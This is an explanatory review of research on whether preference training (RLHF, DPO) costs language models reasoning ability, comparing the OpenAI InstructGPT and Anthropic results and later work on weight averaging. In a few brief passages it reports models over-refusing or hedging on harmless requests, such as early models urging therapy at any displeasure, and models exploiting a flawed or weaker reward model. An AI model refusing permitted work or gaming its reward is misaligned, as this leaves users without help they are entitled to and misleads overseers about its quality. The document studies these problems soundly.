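# Does Preference Training Harm Reasoning in Language Models? The Early Results, the Beliefs They Shaped and the Later Evidence

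## Preference training, reasoning and how one could harm the other

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word is, given a stretch of text. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it in stages. One stage, preference training, uses judgements by people or other AI models about which of two or more answers is better.

Many people who work with language models believe that preference training makes a model reason worse. The blunt version is that it makes models dumber, so that a model trained only on internet text can do things that the assistant built from it can't. A year before ChatGPT's release, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) described a milder version, a general concern that "aligned" models, meaning models that behave as their developers intend, may be weaker than unaligned ones.

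If that is right, developers have a reason to do less alignment. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) warned in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, that a technique that greatly reduces ability might not be adopted. Jan Leike argued in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that customers who care about some capability will move to a competitor whose model is less aligned but better at it. Because switching between models is so easy, he wrote, even a 10% penalty might be prohibitive. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less than either, though he noted that this was only a correlation.

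The same essay also gives the main counterargument, which is that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to untuned models of similar size, because an untuned model isn't trained to be helpful. The commercial argument therefore depends on which abilities preference training weakens and by how much. Developers act on the loss they expect, so a false belief about it can do as much damage as a true one.

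### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first, and most of what a model knows comes from it. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, puts the usual amount of text at 1 to 20 trillion tokens, a token being a word or a fragment of one. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log \hat{\pi}_\theta\big(x^{(n)}_{t+1}\mid x^{(n)}_{1:t}\big)$$

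where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x^{(n)}_t$ is token number $t$ of document $n$, and $\hat{\pi}_\theta$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. The result is a base model. It continues text, which is a different thing from answering questions. When Ouyang and colleagues showed the base model GPT-3 some code and asked what the list C in it was for, one of its completions consisted of four multiple-choice options, A to D. It answered the question properly about half the time.

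Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with much of this by training the model to imitate example answers written by people. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts.

Then comes preference training. Its older form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two steps. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and from those rankings Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score. They then trained the language model to raise that score, using a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective of this second step as

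$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $\mathcal{D}$ and $y$ is an answer. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability under the starting model (normally the SFT model), and $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score. $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers that the model in training produces. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for diverging. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start incurs a penalty of $\beta\ln 10$,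 or about $2.3\beta$, and needs that much extra reward to offset it.

This second half of the objective is the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for it. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, so that the model doesn't collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Neither reason is about preserving ability as such. The penalty also applies only to prompts drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. If $\mathcal{D}$ holds customer requests and no geometry, nothing in the formula directly protects geometry. (Ouyang and colleagues, who saw losses on some public benchmarks, mixed pretraining text back into the training to counter them.)

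Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result, that the best possible model under the RLHF objective has the form

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. Turn this round and the reward becomes $\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two answers to the same prompt that extra term cancels, which is lucky, because nobody can afford to compute $Z(x)$. What remains is a loss on pairs of answers. Write $h(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the log-ratio of an answer, which is positive if training has made the answer likelier than it was at the start and negative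 if it has made it less likely. The loss on one pair is then

$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]\big)$$

with $y_w$ the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimizes the average of this loss over all the pairs. There is no explicit KL penalty any more. The constraint enters through $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ still governs its strength.

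The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall even when the model becomes less likely to write the good answer. For example, the loss falls if training halves the probability of the chosen answer and cuts that of the rejected one to a hundredth of its earlier value. This drop in the chosen answer's probability is called likelihood displacement. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on controlling the sentiment of generated text, summarization and dialogue, but not on mathematics, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. They found that it did as well as PPO-based RLHF or better on the tasks they tested.

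Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a program that compares the model's final answer with the known solution, or runs its code against tests, and rewards the model for passing. Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, get much of their skill from RLVR. Krishnamurthy groups RLVR with RLHF and DPO as "alignment training". That grouping is reasonable for a textbook but bad for this question, because RLVR rewards correct answers directly, whereas preference training rewards answers that a judge liked.

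### What "alignment tax" first meant

The feared loss is usually called the "alignment tax", a phrase that originally had a wider meaning. The idea goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. His *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017) argued that aligning an advanced AI takes more time because it requires extra code and testing and rules out always doing things the fastest way.

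Wiktionary's earliest source for the term *alignment tax* is a talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at a conference in San Francisco in August 2019. Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky with the idea, described a possible tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and an AI that is competent. He called the tax "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment." He was discussing a strategic choice in building powerful AI, without reference to benchmarks. The entry for *alignment tax* on the forum LessWrong also defines the term broadly, to include developer time, extra computation and lost performance.

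In December 2021, Askell and colleagues made the idea measurable. People who cite their paper as evidence for or against an alignment tax often miss that, although it also studied preference models, its tax experiments involved no preference training of the assistant. The intervention was a prompt of fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. They also tried "context distillation", which trains the model to behave without the prompt as it would have behaved with it. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made the smaller models significantly worse and the models of 13 and 52 billion parameters noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt and distillation both made models of every size slightly worse. Askell and colleagues added that heavier interventions might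 well do harm that theirs did not.

By the following March, Ouyang and colleagues were using the phrase "alignment tax" for the drop in scores on public datasets after RLHF, and this narrow sense became the usual one. Leike defines it most clearly. If the unaligned model scores $Z$ on some capability and the aligned one scores $Z' < Z$, there is a performance tax on that capability. He also proposed measuring the tax in computation. If the aligned model must make two attempts at everything and keep the better one to get back to $Z$, the tax is 100%. A tax in this sense is always specific to one capability, and it can be negative.

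### Accuracy, calibration, variety and willingness

Suppose a maths problem has the answer 42, and a model attempts it before and after preference training. Several different kinds of change could lead someone to report that the training did harm.

The model may now get 41. Most people picture this loss of accuracy on multi-step problems when they hear that a model "reasons worse".

After preference training, a model may still get the right answer but with the wrong confidence. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. In an example from Askell and colleagues, a calibrated model that claims 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. Suppose a model solves 70 problems out of 100 both before and after training, but its average confidence rises from 70% to 95%. Its calibration is now much worse, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

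Preference training can also reduce the variety of a model's solutions. Asked the same question a hundred times, the model may give one solution every time where it once found five. A severe case is called mode collapse. Accuracy can still rise, since the remaining solution may be the correct one, but the loss of variety hurts anyone who samples many attempts and needs only one to succeed. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) uses its title phrase for this growing sameness in aligned models' responses, so two papers can both report an "alignment tax" while measuring entirely different things.

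Finally, the model may decline to answer, or qualify its answer so heavily that it is hard to find. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues remark that the pumpkin would probably explode. An automatic grader would mark such a reply wrong, though nothing in it suggests that the model had lost the knowledge needed to answer.

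*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, similarly concludes that the studies grouped under "alignment tax" measure different aspects of a trade-off and don't justify assuming that some loss of usefulness is unavoidable.

### How accuracy could fall

There are at least four routes by which preference training could lower accuracy on multi-step problems, and they predict different things.

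*Forgetting.* Any further training changes the model's parameters, including some that earlier skills may depend on. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) treats the alignment tax as an instance of the old problem of learning new tasks without losing earlier ones. SFT on the same subject matter could cause forgetting just as well as preference training. The damage should be worst on skills that the new data never exercise. It should also be smaller in large models if they forget less, as Askell and colleagues assume.

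The first of those expectations is too simple, to judge by one recent experiment. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a model of 4 billion parameters with a variant of DPO on questions about company filings, then tested it on two tasks that the preference pairs didn't cover. Accuracy at sorting queries into five categories fell by 30 points. Accuracy at extracting a company's ticker symbol, a section name and a date fell by about half a point. (The extraction task did share companies and sections with the training material, which may have sheltered it.)

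*A flawed reward.* The reward model is an imperfect substitute for human judgement. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models to check this, the models predicted the choices of unfamiliar labelers about 70% of the time, and the labelers themselves agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. A labeler who can't follow a proof will tend to reward one that looks correct. Training a language model hard enough on a reward learned from such judgements should make its answers look more convincing but somewhat less accurate. The reward would then keep rising while accuracy fell, and the fall would begin sooner when $\beta$ is small. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it learns from the same kind of judgement and inherits the same mistakes.

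Preference training could harm reasoning by teaching a model to skip steps. Language models solve more problems when they write out their working. If judges prefer short replies, the model learns to leave out the working that made its answers correct. This is plausible, since Askell and colleagues' definition of helpfulness includes doing the task as concisely and efficiently as possible. Training toward long answers could also hurt tasks that need short ones. In Yuan's data, most of the chosen answers were long analyses of around 200 words, and the task that suffered most required only a label. Yuan notes the coincidence without claiming a cause. A loss caused by style should be easy to reverse, so one can test for it by explicitly asking the model to show its steps and seeing whether the score recovers.

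*Refusing.* Safety fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but the model may refuse harmless ones too. Ordinary preference training can also lead to hedging. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT hedged partly because their instructions told labelers to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model learned this preference. Leike counts refusals of legitimate requests as a performance tax. They are one for customers, but they should be counted separately from any loss of reasoning ability.

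Forgetting and a flawed reward could damage a model's ability to reason, while skipped steps and refusals mostly change how the model uses an ability it still has. Either kind of change can lower a test score by the same amount, so comparing one score from before training with one from after does little to show whether the model has lost the ability.

### What a fair test needs

Most of the evidence comes from four benchmarks.

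- GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, each of which takes a few steps of arithmetic.
- MATH has 12,500 problems from secondary-school mathematics competitions.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a yearly paper of fifteen hard problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.
- MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from law to physics, and tests knowledge at least as much as reasoning.

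Scores on a reasoning benchmark can show the effect of preference training only if the models compared descend from the same pretrained model. Two assistants from different companies differ in pretraining text, size and much else, and any of these differences could explain a gap between their scores.

The comparison also has to isolate preference training, and much of the literature fails to do this. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* defines the tax as the pretrained model's score minus the score after safety training, which may include SFT, DPO or both. That is a sensible measure of the whole process, but it can't show whether preference training did the damage, because the difference also includes the effect of SFT. To test preference training, the "before" score has to come from the SFT model that preference training started from. Yuan did this, starting eight training runs from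 the same SFT checkpoint. An even better test would give a second copy of that checkpoint the same amount of extra training by imitation alone, to separate the effect of preferences from the effect of training for longer.

Scoring has to tolerate changes of format. Partway through Yuan's training, accuracy on the extraction task seemed to collapse to 61.6% on average under strict string matching, because the model had started to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1" (or the reverse). A scorer that treated the two as equal put accuracy at 98.8%. It still found the 30-point loss on sorting queries, so lenient scoring doesn't make every loss disappear. Base models need some tolerance too. GPT-3 gave its multiple-choice reply about the list C without having been prompted to answer questions, and a test that scored the reply as ignorance would make any later training look more effective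 than it was.

A finding of "no significant drop" also needs care, because a small enough test will never detect one. Yuan set a margin of five points in advance and counted an ability as preserved only if the statistics could rule out a larger change. Extraction passed, but a third task, writing structured commands for a search tool, failed because it lost 3.5 points on average and the data couldn't rule out a loss of more than five.

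The test also has to cover more than one model size. If Askell and colleagues had tested only their small models, they would have reported that a polite prompt damages programming ability, but at 13 and 52 billion parameters they found the opposite. Ouyang and colleagues trained models of three sizes, from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters. Yuan's careful experiment used a single small model and adjusted only 0.034% of its parameters, so how a model a hundred times larger would respond to the same pairs is unknown.

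## Two early papers with opposite results, from OpenAI and Anthropic

In March 2022 OpenAI published the InstructGPT paper (Ouyang et al., 2022), which reported that RLHF had lowered GPT-3's scores on several public tests. A month later, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) reported that RLHF made small models worse but large ones slightly better. Both teams trained a reward model on human comparisons and then used PPO to raise the scores it gave their language models' answers. Their results were nearly opposite, but both are probably correct, because the teams gave their models very different tests.

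### OpenAI's losses

Ouyang and colleagues compared four versions of the same 175-billion-parameter model. GPT-3 is the base model, and SFT is GPT-3 trained to imitate the contractors' answers. PPO is the model after plain RLHF, and PPO-ptx is the model after RLHF with ordinary pretraining text mixed in. OpenAI calls this last version InstructGPT.

The scores below are "few-shot", meaning the prompt contained solved examples before the question. The examples were four other passages with their questions for DROP and fifteen sentence pairs for translation. A "zero-shot" prompt contains no examples. Higher scores are better.

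| Test | Task | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | write the answer to a question that needs counting or comparing facts in a passage | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| SQuADv2 | write the answer to a factual question about a passage | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| QuAC | the same, in a running conversation | 45.38 | 48.77 | 36.00 | 46.99 |
| French to English | write a translation | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
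| WSC | write which noun a pronoun refers to | 79.8 | 77.9 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
| HellaSwag | choose the most sensible continuation | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE | choose whether a passage supports a conclusion | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| SST | choose whether a snippet is positive or negative | 94.4 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 93.8 |

Plain PPO cost the model 7.5 points on DROP, almost 18 on SQuADv2 and more than 13 on translation. On RTE it gained nearly 10 points, and PPO-ptx gained 15. (RTE has only 277 questions, so ten points is about 27 questions.)

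Some of the damage came before any preference training. SFT alone lowered scores by 4 points on SQuADv2 and 5 on translation. The clearest case is DROP without examples, where GPT-3 scored 27.53, the SFT model 15.79, PPO 13.08 and PPO-ptx 15.23. About four fifths of the drop from GPT-3 to PPO had therefore already occurred after SFT. Yet with four solved passages in the prompt, the same SFT model scored 35.85, slightly more than GPT-3. Evidently it could still do the task, and a few examples were enough to make it answer in a form that scored well.

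The difference between the SFT and PPO columns reflects a change of starting point as well as the effect of preference training. Ouyang and colleagues trained the SFT model in the table on sixteen passes through the contractors' answers, but they started RLHF from a different model, trained on only two passes with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The paper gives no full set of scores for that starting model.

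One experiment on the smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, comes closer to a clean comparison. Ouyang and colleagues ran PPO-ptx for twice the usual length, with three random seeds, and tested the model along the way. It started out better than GPT-3 on both DROP and SQuADv2 but fell slightly below GPT-3 on both as training went on. The starting scores come from the same model that was being trained, so the RLHF run itself lowered them. The loss was small, but PPO-ptx already includes the remedy for such losses.

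### Mixing in pretraining text

The remedy was to make the model keep practising what it had learned in pretraining. In the notation of the RLHF objective given earlier, PPO-ptx maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

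The new term at the end is the ordinary pretraining objective, applied to text from $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pretrain}}$, GPT-3's pretraining data. Ouyang and colleagues set $\gamma$, the weight of this term, to 27.8. They used eight pretraining examples for each of the 256,000 answers that the model wrote during RLHF, or about two million examples in total. For each small batch, they computed one gradient (the direction in which to adjust the parameters) for the reward and another for the pretraining text, multiplied the second by $\gamma$ and added the two.

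This brought the SQuADv2 score back to GPT-3's level in the few-shot test and recovered about three quarters of the loss on DROP and on translation. The HellaSwag score ended up above GPT-3's. The extra term lowered the reward model's score, but the labelers' ratings hardly depended on the exact value of $\gamma$.

A simpler idea is to raise the KL penalty to keep the model closer to where it began. Ouyang and colleagues tried this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, without the pretraining text and with GPT-3 itself as the reference model. They raised $\beta$ to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value of 0.02. Scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still didn't recover, and the reward fell sharply.

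The penalty covers only the training prompts, here requests from OpenAI's customers, so even an infinitely strong penalty need not turn the model back into GPT-3 on other kinds of text. The model can match GPT-3 on slogans and short stories and still behave differently on a passage about census figures. Ouyang and colleagues similarly concluded that the pretraining data itself is critical for keeping the pretrained model's abilities.

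The OpenAI researchers called their results "good news for RLHF as a low-tax alignment technique", since they had undone most of the losses and labelers still preferred the model's answers. The RLHF run for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. They also said that more work was needed on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation, where PPO-ptx still trailed GPT-3 in at least some settings.

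### What the tests could detect

The tests in OpenAI's table are mostly reading comprehension and translation, and none is a mathematics test. The nearest thing to multi-step reasoning is DROP ("discrete reasoning over the content of paragraphs"). In one example, a passage gives the percentage of a city's population in each of five age groups, and the model has to name the second-largest group. It must compare the five percentages and answer "25 to 44", which has 15.3% of the population, behind 18 to 24 with 55.2%.

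The models wrote their answers at temperature 0, always taking the most probable next token, and Ouyang and colleagues cut each answer at the first line break. A model that put its working on one line and its conclusion on the next would have lost the conclusion, so the tests left no room for reasoning at length.

The reading tests use a score called F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the target:

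$$P=\frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in the answer}},\qquad R=\frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in the target}},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a model replies "The answer is 25 to 44". Scorers of this kind usually drop articles, which leaves five words, three of them in the target. So $P=3/5$, $R=3/3$ and $F_1=0.75$. The reply is correct but loses a quarter of the credit. (If the scorer keeps the article, the reply gets 0.67.) A fuller reply, "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44, at 15.3%", has twelve words without its articles and scores only 0.40. The wrong answer "18 to 24" shares only the word "to" with the target but still scores 0.33, nearly as much as the fuller correct reply.

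This could greatly affect the scores in the table. Suppose every answer and every target is three words long, and a model gives GPT-3's exact answers but puts "The answer is" before each one. It would score about 26.5 on DROP, compared with 35.27 for GPT-3 and 27.78 for PPO. The penalty would be larger with one-word answers, since "The answer is 7" scores only 0.5 when the target is "7".

BLEU, the translation score, has a similar weakness. It counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference, so a good translation in different words loses points.

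A model can also lose points on SQuADv2 when a question has no answer in the passage. The prompt tells the model to reply "Not in background" in that case. A model that wrote "The passage doesn't say" would have understood correctly, but its reply would share no words with the expected one.

The scores give only indirect evidence of whether the PPO model really wrote like this. The three tests with fixed options are a useful check because Ouyang and colleagues compared the probabilities of the options, so the model's phrasing played no part. On those tests, the largest PPO model scored an average of 2.2 points higher than GPT-3 with examples and 4.2 points higher without. Most of this gain came from RTE, and the HellaSwag score fell. On the five tests in the table that required written answers, the PPO model scored between 7 and 18 points lower than GPT-3. The score for summaries of news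 articles, where the expected answer is several sentences long, rose from 0.196 to 0.227.

A pure loss of ability is also hard to believe when the models are compared by size. Without examples in the prompt, the 175-billion-parameter PPO model scored 43.68 on SQuADv2, below the 45.37 of the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO model. RLHF is unlikely to have made the larger model a worse reader than one less than a hundredth its size. A change in how the larger model phrases its answers is the likelier explanation.

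Some of the loss on DROP may be real, however. The few-shot prompts included short answers to questions about four passages, and PPO still lost 7.5 points. Those examples could be expected to correct wordiness alone, as they seem to have done for the SFT model. OpenAI released the models' written answers with the paper, so anyone can rescore them more leniently.

These tests may also matter little to users. Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' requests, and open-ended writing and brainstorming about 57%.

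### Anthropic's gains

Bai and colleagues trained seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked with a model and picked one of two replies at each turn. Some asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful reply, so that the reward model would learn to give such replies low scores. RLHF then started from models that had been trained to act like an assistant through context distillation. Bai and colleagues did no SFT on human-written answers and mixed in no pretraining text.

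Bai and colleagues tested the resulting models on seven benchmarks: MMLU, Lambada, HellaSwag, TriviaQA, and three sets of school-level science questions, OpenBookQA and the easy and hard halves of ARC. On average across the benchmarks, the small models did worse after RLHF. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than their base models in the zero-shot tests and about as well in the few-shot tests. The researchers called the gains "alignment bonuses". Their answer to whether alignment training compromises a large model's abilities was "an almost-categorical no".

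The bonus appears in the zero-shot results but not the few-shot results, so it seems to come from a better grasp of what kind of answer a question requires. A base model often can't infer this from the question alone, and solved examples show it. If RLHF had made the models smarter, one would expect a gain with examples as well. The format of the questions may also have contributed. Bai and colleagues listed the answer options in the prompt and noticed that this layout tends to help large models and hurt small ones, which produces sudden jumps in the scores as size increases.

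Programming was a harder test, because the crowdworkers' conversations contained hardly any code. Bai and colleagues applied their usual conversational RLHF to models that had further training on Python code from GitHub. They then tested the models on HumanEval, a set of small programming problems in which the model completes Python functions and is graded by running the code. Again, the small models did worse after RLHF and the larger ones did better.

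For the 52-billion-parameter model, they also measured "pass@k", the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts works. They tried ten combinations of sampling settings for each model and kept the best one for each $k$. The RLHF model scored higher at every $k$ they tried, from 1 to 100. Programs were scored only on whether they passed their tests, so wordiness can't explain this result. It is the best evidence in either paper that RLHF can leave a multi-step skill intact.

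This is weak evidence that RLHF improves coding, though. Bai and colleagues describe the gains as modest, and a base code model with a couple of examples in its prompt did slightly better than the RLHF model. When the prompt contained faulty code, which usually makes a model write worse code, the RLHF models did no better than the models they were trained from.

Bai and colleagues also asked whether RLHF teaches a model anything new or just makes it favor some of the things it could already do. Their evidence was that, for much of training, the reward rose in a nearly straight line with $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the divergence from the starting model. When a change to the model is small, the divergence grows with the square of the change and the reward grows in proportion to the change, so the reward should rise in a straight line with $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. A straight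 line therefore suggests that the model is still close to where it began. They suggested, only as a conjecture, that RLHF mostly selects from existing behavior in this region. That conjecture would fit a result in which large models neither lost nor gained much.

Bai and colleagues did run into a problem earlier in the project. Many of their models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues blamed too much optimization for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and they partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of requests for help. Customers would certainly have considered the earlier models worse, but none of the paper's benchmarks would have revealed the problem, and the models could still have scored very well on multiple-choice questions.

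### Why the results differ

Different tests probably explain most of the disagreement. HellaSwag is the only ability benchmark that both papers used. OpenAI's plain PPO model lost 3 points on it and PPO-ptx gained 3, while Anthropic's large models gained. Most of Anthropic's other benchmarks are multiple-choice, and plain PPO also slightly improved OpenAI's largest model on the multiple-choice tests it took. OpenAI's big losses were on tests that compare a written answer word by word with a reference, and Anthropic hardly used such tests. Anthropic's large models improved on every benchmark except TriviaQA, where a model normally has to write the answer.

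(Multiple choice isn't a perfect measure either. RLHF narrows the range of what a model is likely to write, and Bai and colleagues warned that in a rigid format every valid answer may be something the model would rarely write. Their RLHF models were more than ten times less likely than ordinary ones to complete "The CEO was a" with a gendered word, which made one of their bias tests mostly noise.)

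The SFT stage explains another part of the difference. OpenAI's SFT model had already lost 12 points on zero-shot DROP and 5 on few-shot translation before PPO, and Anthropic had no SFT stage. But SFT can't explain the whole difference, because OpenAI's PPO model scored well below its SFT model on SQuADv2 and translation, even with examples in the prompt.

Bai and colleagues stressed model size as an explanation. In a footnote to their main finding, they warned that alignment work on small models alone "could lead to erroneous conclusions if naively extrapolated to larger models". They expected large models to forget less when learning something new, and their scores were consistent with this.

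OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model lost more than its smaller ones, the opposite of what we would expect if large models were immune to the alignment tax. Between SFT and PPO, the few-shot score on SQuADv2 rose by 1.5 points at 1.3 billion parameters, but fell by 1.6 at 6 billion and by 14 at 175 billion. Model size alone therefore can't explain the papers' opposite results, and the footnote's advice applies better to Anthropic's setup than to RLHF in general.

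Part of the apparent effect of model size may come from the data. Almost all of Anthropic's comparisons were between replies from 52-billion-parameter models. Small models write differently, so their reward models were scoring text unlike their training data. Bai and colleagues raise this as a caveat to their finding about small models, which they also found harder to train stably. OpenAI had a mismatch in the other direction. It used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for every model size, because training one with 175 billion parameters was unstable. Bai and colleagues found that smaller reward models are easier to exploit, so OpenAI's largest model may have learned to get high scores from a much weaker reward model. Neither team tested that explanation directly.

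Anthropic penalized its models for diverging from their starting point, but this KL penalty was too weak to explain why they kept their scores. It was 0.001 per unit of divergence, against OpenAI's 0.02. The divergence normally stayed below 100, so the total penalty was less than 0.1. A reward difference of 0.1 corresponds to only a 52.5% chance that a judge prefers the higher-scoring answer. Bai and colleagues thought that they might not have needed the penalty at all.

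The data also differed. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts from its customers. Anthropic used 137,000 from its crowdworkers' conversations and another 369,000 that a model had written, and it trained for harmlessness as well as helpfulness. Any of these differences could matter, but the two papers can't show which did because they differed in so many ways at once.

### Averaging the weights

A later paper, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023), happened to combine the two designs by training a model on Anthropic's published preference data and testing it on tasks much like OpenAI's. The final version appeared at the language-processing conference EMNLP in November 2024. The main model was OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues first gave it SFT on conversations with a chatbot that users had shared. They measured every later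 loss from that SFT model, which is the right baseline for a test of preference training.

For most of the work they used a simple form of RLHF called rejection sampling fine-tuning. In each round the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts. The reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and they then trained the language model to imitate those answers. They also checked their findings with PPO and DPO.

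As the reward rose, reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and translation from French steadily worsened, while accuracy on multiple-choice tests of common sense and general knowledge rose at first and fell later. So a model trained on Anthropic's preference data could still get worse at the kinds of task OpenAI tested. At least early in training, results again differed between written answers and multiple choice, which supports the view that much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. But the model had only 3 billion parameters, so the result can't show whether size also matters. Lin and colleagues scored reading by F1 and translation by BLEU, so a change of style could again account for part of the loss.

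They went on to compare ways of reducing the tax. The one that worked best was to average the parameters of the model before RLHF, $\theta_0$, with those of the model after it, $\theta$:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

Averaging gives the SFT model at $\alpha=0$ and the RLHF model at $\alpha=1$. Trying several values of $\alpha$ requires no further training and can be done in an afternoon. At a given reward, averaging preserved more of the other scores than nearly every rival method, including early stopping, penalizing parameter changes and training only a small set of added parameters.

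Two of the alternatives to averaging that Lin and colleagues tested are relevant to OpenAI's results. A stronger KL penalty reduced the losses somewhat but was much less effective than averaging, which agrees with what Ouyang and colleagues found. Lin and colleagues also tried mixing in pretraining data, up to four times as much as the RLHF data. This worked better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. Their explanation is that OpenLLaMA's pretraining data contains 1.2 trillion tokens, so even a large sample is a tiny fraction of it and may include very little text that exercises a given skill.

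Why should the average of two models be better than a compromise between them? Lin and colleagues analyzed a toy case in which each of two models relies on $n$ features of its input, $n_o$ of which they share, and each feature fails with probability $p$. They compared the benefit of averaging when the two tasks have the same set of possible answers, $\xi^{(1)}$, with the benefit when the tasks have no answers in common, $\xi^{(2)}$:

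$$\xi^{(1)}-\xi^{(2)}=F_p\!\left(\frac{\sqrt2\,(1-p)\,n}{\sqrt{n+n_o}}\right)-F_p\big((1-p)\sqrt n\big)\;\ge\;0$$

$F_p$ is a cumulative distribution function, so it grows with its argument. If the models rely on the same features, $n_o=n$ and the difference is zero. If they share none, the first argument is $\sqrt2$ times the second. Averaging therefore helps most when two models solve similar tasks in different ways, because different features are less likely to fail together.

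This is a long way from a real language model, but it suggested that averaging should help most in the early layers, which handle basic features, such as the meanings of words, that reading, translation and conversation all need. Lin and colleagues tested this by averaging only the first 8 of OpenLLaMA's 26 layers, and both the reward and the other scores improved. They then built a version of the method that divides the layers into three blocks and looks for the best ratio for each.

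They tried that version on two larger open models already trained with DPO. Zephyr-7B-β's scores rose from 37.47 to 38.93 on reading comprehension, from 66.34 to 66.55 on common sense and from 36.55 to 37.23 on translation. With GPT-4 as the judge, its answers also beat GPT-4's slightly more often, 9.32% of the time instead of 8.10%. On Zephyr-7B-Gemma, the reading score rose from 41.15 to 42.45 and the other scores rose by less than a point. These gains are small, and without scores for the same models before DPO, we can't tell how much of the original loss they recover.

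Lin and colleagues recommend $\alpha=0.2$ and report that it reduces the tax without lowering the reward. This claim is rather striking because their formula, taken literally, puts four fifths of the weight on the model from before RLHF. It is also hard to square with their earlier finding that all the basic methods they tried, including averaging, lost some reward. They concede that their method doesn't remove the tax completely.

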